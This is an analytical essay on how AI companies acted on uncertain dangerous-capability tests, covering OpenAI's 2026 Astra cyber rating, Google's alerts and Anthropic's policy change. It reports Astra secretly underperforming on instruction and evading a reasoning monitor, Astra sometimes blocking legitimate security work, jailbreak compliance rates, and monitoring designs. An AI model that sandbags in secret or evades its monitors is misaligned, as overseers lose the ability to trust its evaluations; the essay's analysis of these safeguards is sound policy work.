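The models improved a great deal while the alert was on. Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges on Google's main test of cyber skills, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them about three months later. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 challenges in a harder set that Google had ready. Outsiders learn very little from an alert that stays on through several models unless the company also reports how much of the safety buffer is left, which Google has not done.

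### Astra, August 2026

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. It based this conclusion on tests "over the past few days" and experts' assessments, and announced it the next day.

OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights. It extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including training and tests. It said it would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model, and would recommend security controls for their riskier experiments. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI told the White House about the delay voluntarily, and that this might be the first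 time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

A fuller account followed on 18 August. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the company's first pause in development over safety. OpenAI linked the slowdown to both the evidence about Astra and a separate security incident that did not involve Astra, so the tests were only part of the reason for it.

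The new monitoring uses detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

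On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run, and on 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. By then the company had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and build working attacks on both. Its experts supervised for safety but gave the model no ideas. This was much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, and it closely matched the wording of the threshold.

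The system card of 3 September, the day of release, gives the final classification: Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's leadership decided, after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group, that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The release came with several conditions:

- The public version helps with defensive tasks such as checking code for security problems, but blocks requests to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.
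- A small group of testers got the advanced cyber abilities first. It included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.
- Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.
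- Whenever the model uses tools, a monitor checks its reasoning and actions and can stop the task.

These safeguards have known weaknesses. In a test of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It complied with the rest, although an attacker would also have to get past the filters around the model. OpenAI also warned that Astra would sometimes block legitimate security work.

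Monitoring may become less dependable as models improve. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, but nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that chose to underperform in secret. Astra did this only when instructed, and OpenAI found it better behaved than Sol overall. But the finding is a reason to trust both current safeguards and future warnings less, because OpenAI will judge Astra's successors partly by tests that a model could secretly fail on purpose.

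Outside testing was also incomplete at launch. AISI examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but did not have time to finish the tests in which the model acts as an agent.

### Acting on doubt

Companies repeatedly say that they "cannot rule out" a capability because their easy tests can rule out danger from a weak model but can't show that a strong one is dangerous. Anthropic's models now pass most of its easy biology tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but it also has no strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Long laboratory trials haven't resolved it, because Anthropic found the results of one ambiguous and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

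Google has made "cannot rule out" a formal category. It places a model there, and adds safeguards to match, when it can't use its evidence and threat models to exclude the possibility that the model has reached a Critical level. The judgement includes a margin for the limits of the tests.

A simple calculation supports this caution. Suppose that safeguards would cost $10 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the model turned out to be dangerous. They are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous is more than 0.1%. No current test can establish that the chance is that low for a model near the threshold, so a company that waited for proof of danger before adding safeguards would be making a mistake. But if the only adequate response were a pause costing $1 billion, the chance would have to exceed 10%. Doubt that easily justifies a filter may therefore not justify a long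 pause, and companies' policies are harder to apply in such cases.

When a company acts on uncertain test results, it is also harder to explain the risk clearly. Anthropic admits that its uncertainty makes its case weak when it asks governments and other companies to act. News reports also tend to present a possible risk as a confirmed one. On 18 August, Fortune wrote that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, although OpenAI had said only that Astra "may" meet the Critical threshold.

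One could argue in the companies' defense that caution is worth the loss of a clear line, and these cases support that argument for safeguards as inexpensive as filters and monitoring. But a provisional rating should lead to a definite one. OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra in 25 days, and Google resolved its doubt about Deep Think within about three months. The biology ratings at OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed provisional for much longer, and neither company has set a date for settling them.

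### Anthropic drops its fixed levels

Anthropic's original policy made if-then commitments: if a model reached a certain level, the company would apply safeguards fixed in advance, and it implied that it would pause if they weren't ready. In February 2026 it abandoned most of this structure, keeping the ASL-3 protections but dropping the higher levels and the implied pause. Some stronger measures, including security good enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model's weights, became recommendations for the whole industry.

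One reason was that the thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing one would produce evidence to persuade others to act, but it could seldom say that a model had definitely crossed. It also found governments slower to act than it had hoped, and more interested in competitiveness. It doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone, citing a RAND report that describes the strictest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

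Competitors' behavior mattered too. GovAI describes the argument that if a company pauses while others continue, it may hand the lead to less careful developers and lose its ability to do useful safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting this could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

GovAI's analysts, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, disliked the change at first but came to agree with much of it. They note that the old promise was weaker than it looked, since a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic instead starts with lower safeguards and raises them if others do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a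 promise it won't honour, and they value the new Risk Reports. But they still expect dropping the promise to pause to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously in a way that a worrying report would not. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without matching Anthropic's extra transparency.

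The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is much less forgiving. He objects that nothing in the new policy would stop Anthropic from releasing a finished model. Anthropic promises a strong argument for safety but judges the argument's strength itself, and he thinks a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough. In his view, the earlier fixed levels constrained Anthropic, or at least forced it to admit when it broke its word. He also worries that a company with no duty to prepare for a pause will be unable to carry one out when it needs to. He finds no clear answer in the policy for the situation he considers most likely, in which a strong rival with weaker safeguards is close behind.

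In the Astra case six months later, OpenAI still had a fixed Critical level with duties attached, and it slowed down on its own before it was sure that the model had reached that level. It then released the model within four weeks. So a fixed level can still change what a company does, and a company can pause briefly without losing its place at the frontier. Anthropic's argument still holds in part, because it was mainly about safeguards that no company can build in a few weeks.

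### How much notice the tests gave

The public had between three months and no time at all to prepare before the models in these cases came out.

| Model | First public warning | Release with stronger safeguards | Notice | What the company later found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | February 2025, with Sonnet 3.7 | May 2025 | About three months | Still uncertain in February 2026 |
| ChatGPT agent | 18 June 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 29 days | Biology rating still precautionary for Astra in September 2026 |
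| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (CBRN) | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | None | Below the Critical level |
| GPT-6 Astra (cyber) | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 27 days | At the Critical level |

The companies probably had more warning, at least in 2025, since they don't publish the date on which a test first worried them. Google's cyber alert gave much more notice than its CBRN alert. Several models reached the cyber alert, and months passed without Google finding one at the Critical level.

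OpenAI's policy requires safeguards against Critical capability while a model is in development, so a warning before release can still come too late. By the time the August tests gave a warning, staff were already working with Astra in conditions that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI had received an earlier signal in February, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. It had about six months to prepare for the next level, but it still had to build many of the controls in August.

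The longest advance warning came from a forecast. In July 2023, Anthropic estimated that serious biological risk might be two or three years away, and it activated its ASL-3 protections 22 months later. Such a forecast is too broad for deciding which model to hold back, but it can justify starting work on safeguards that take years to develop.

In a few weeks, OpenAI finished and extended measures it already understood, such as monitoring and isolation. AISI could not complete its tests of Astra in that time, and a few weeks would be no use for building the kind of security that RAND considers impossible today.
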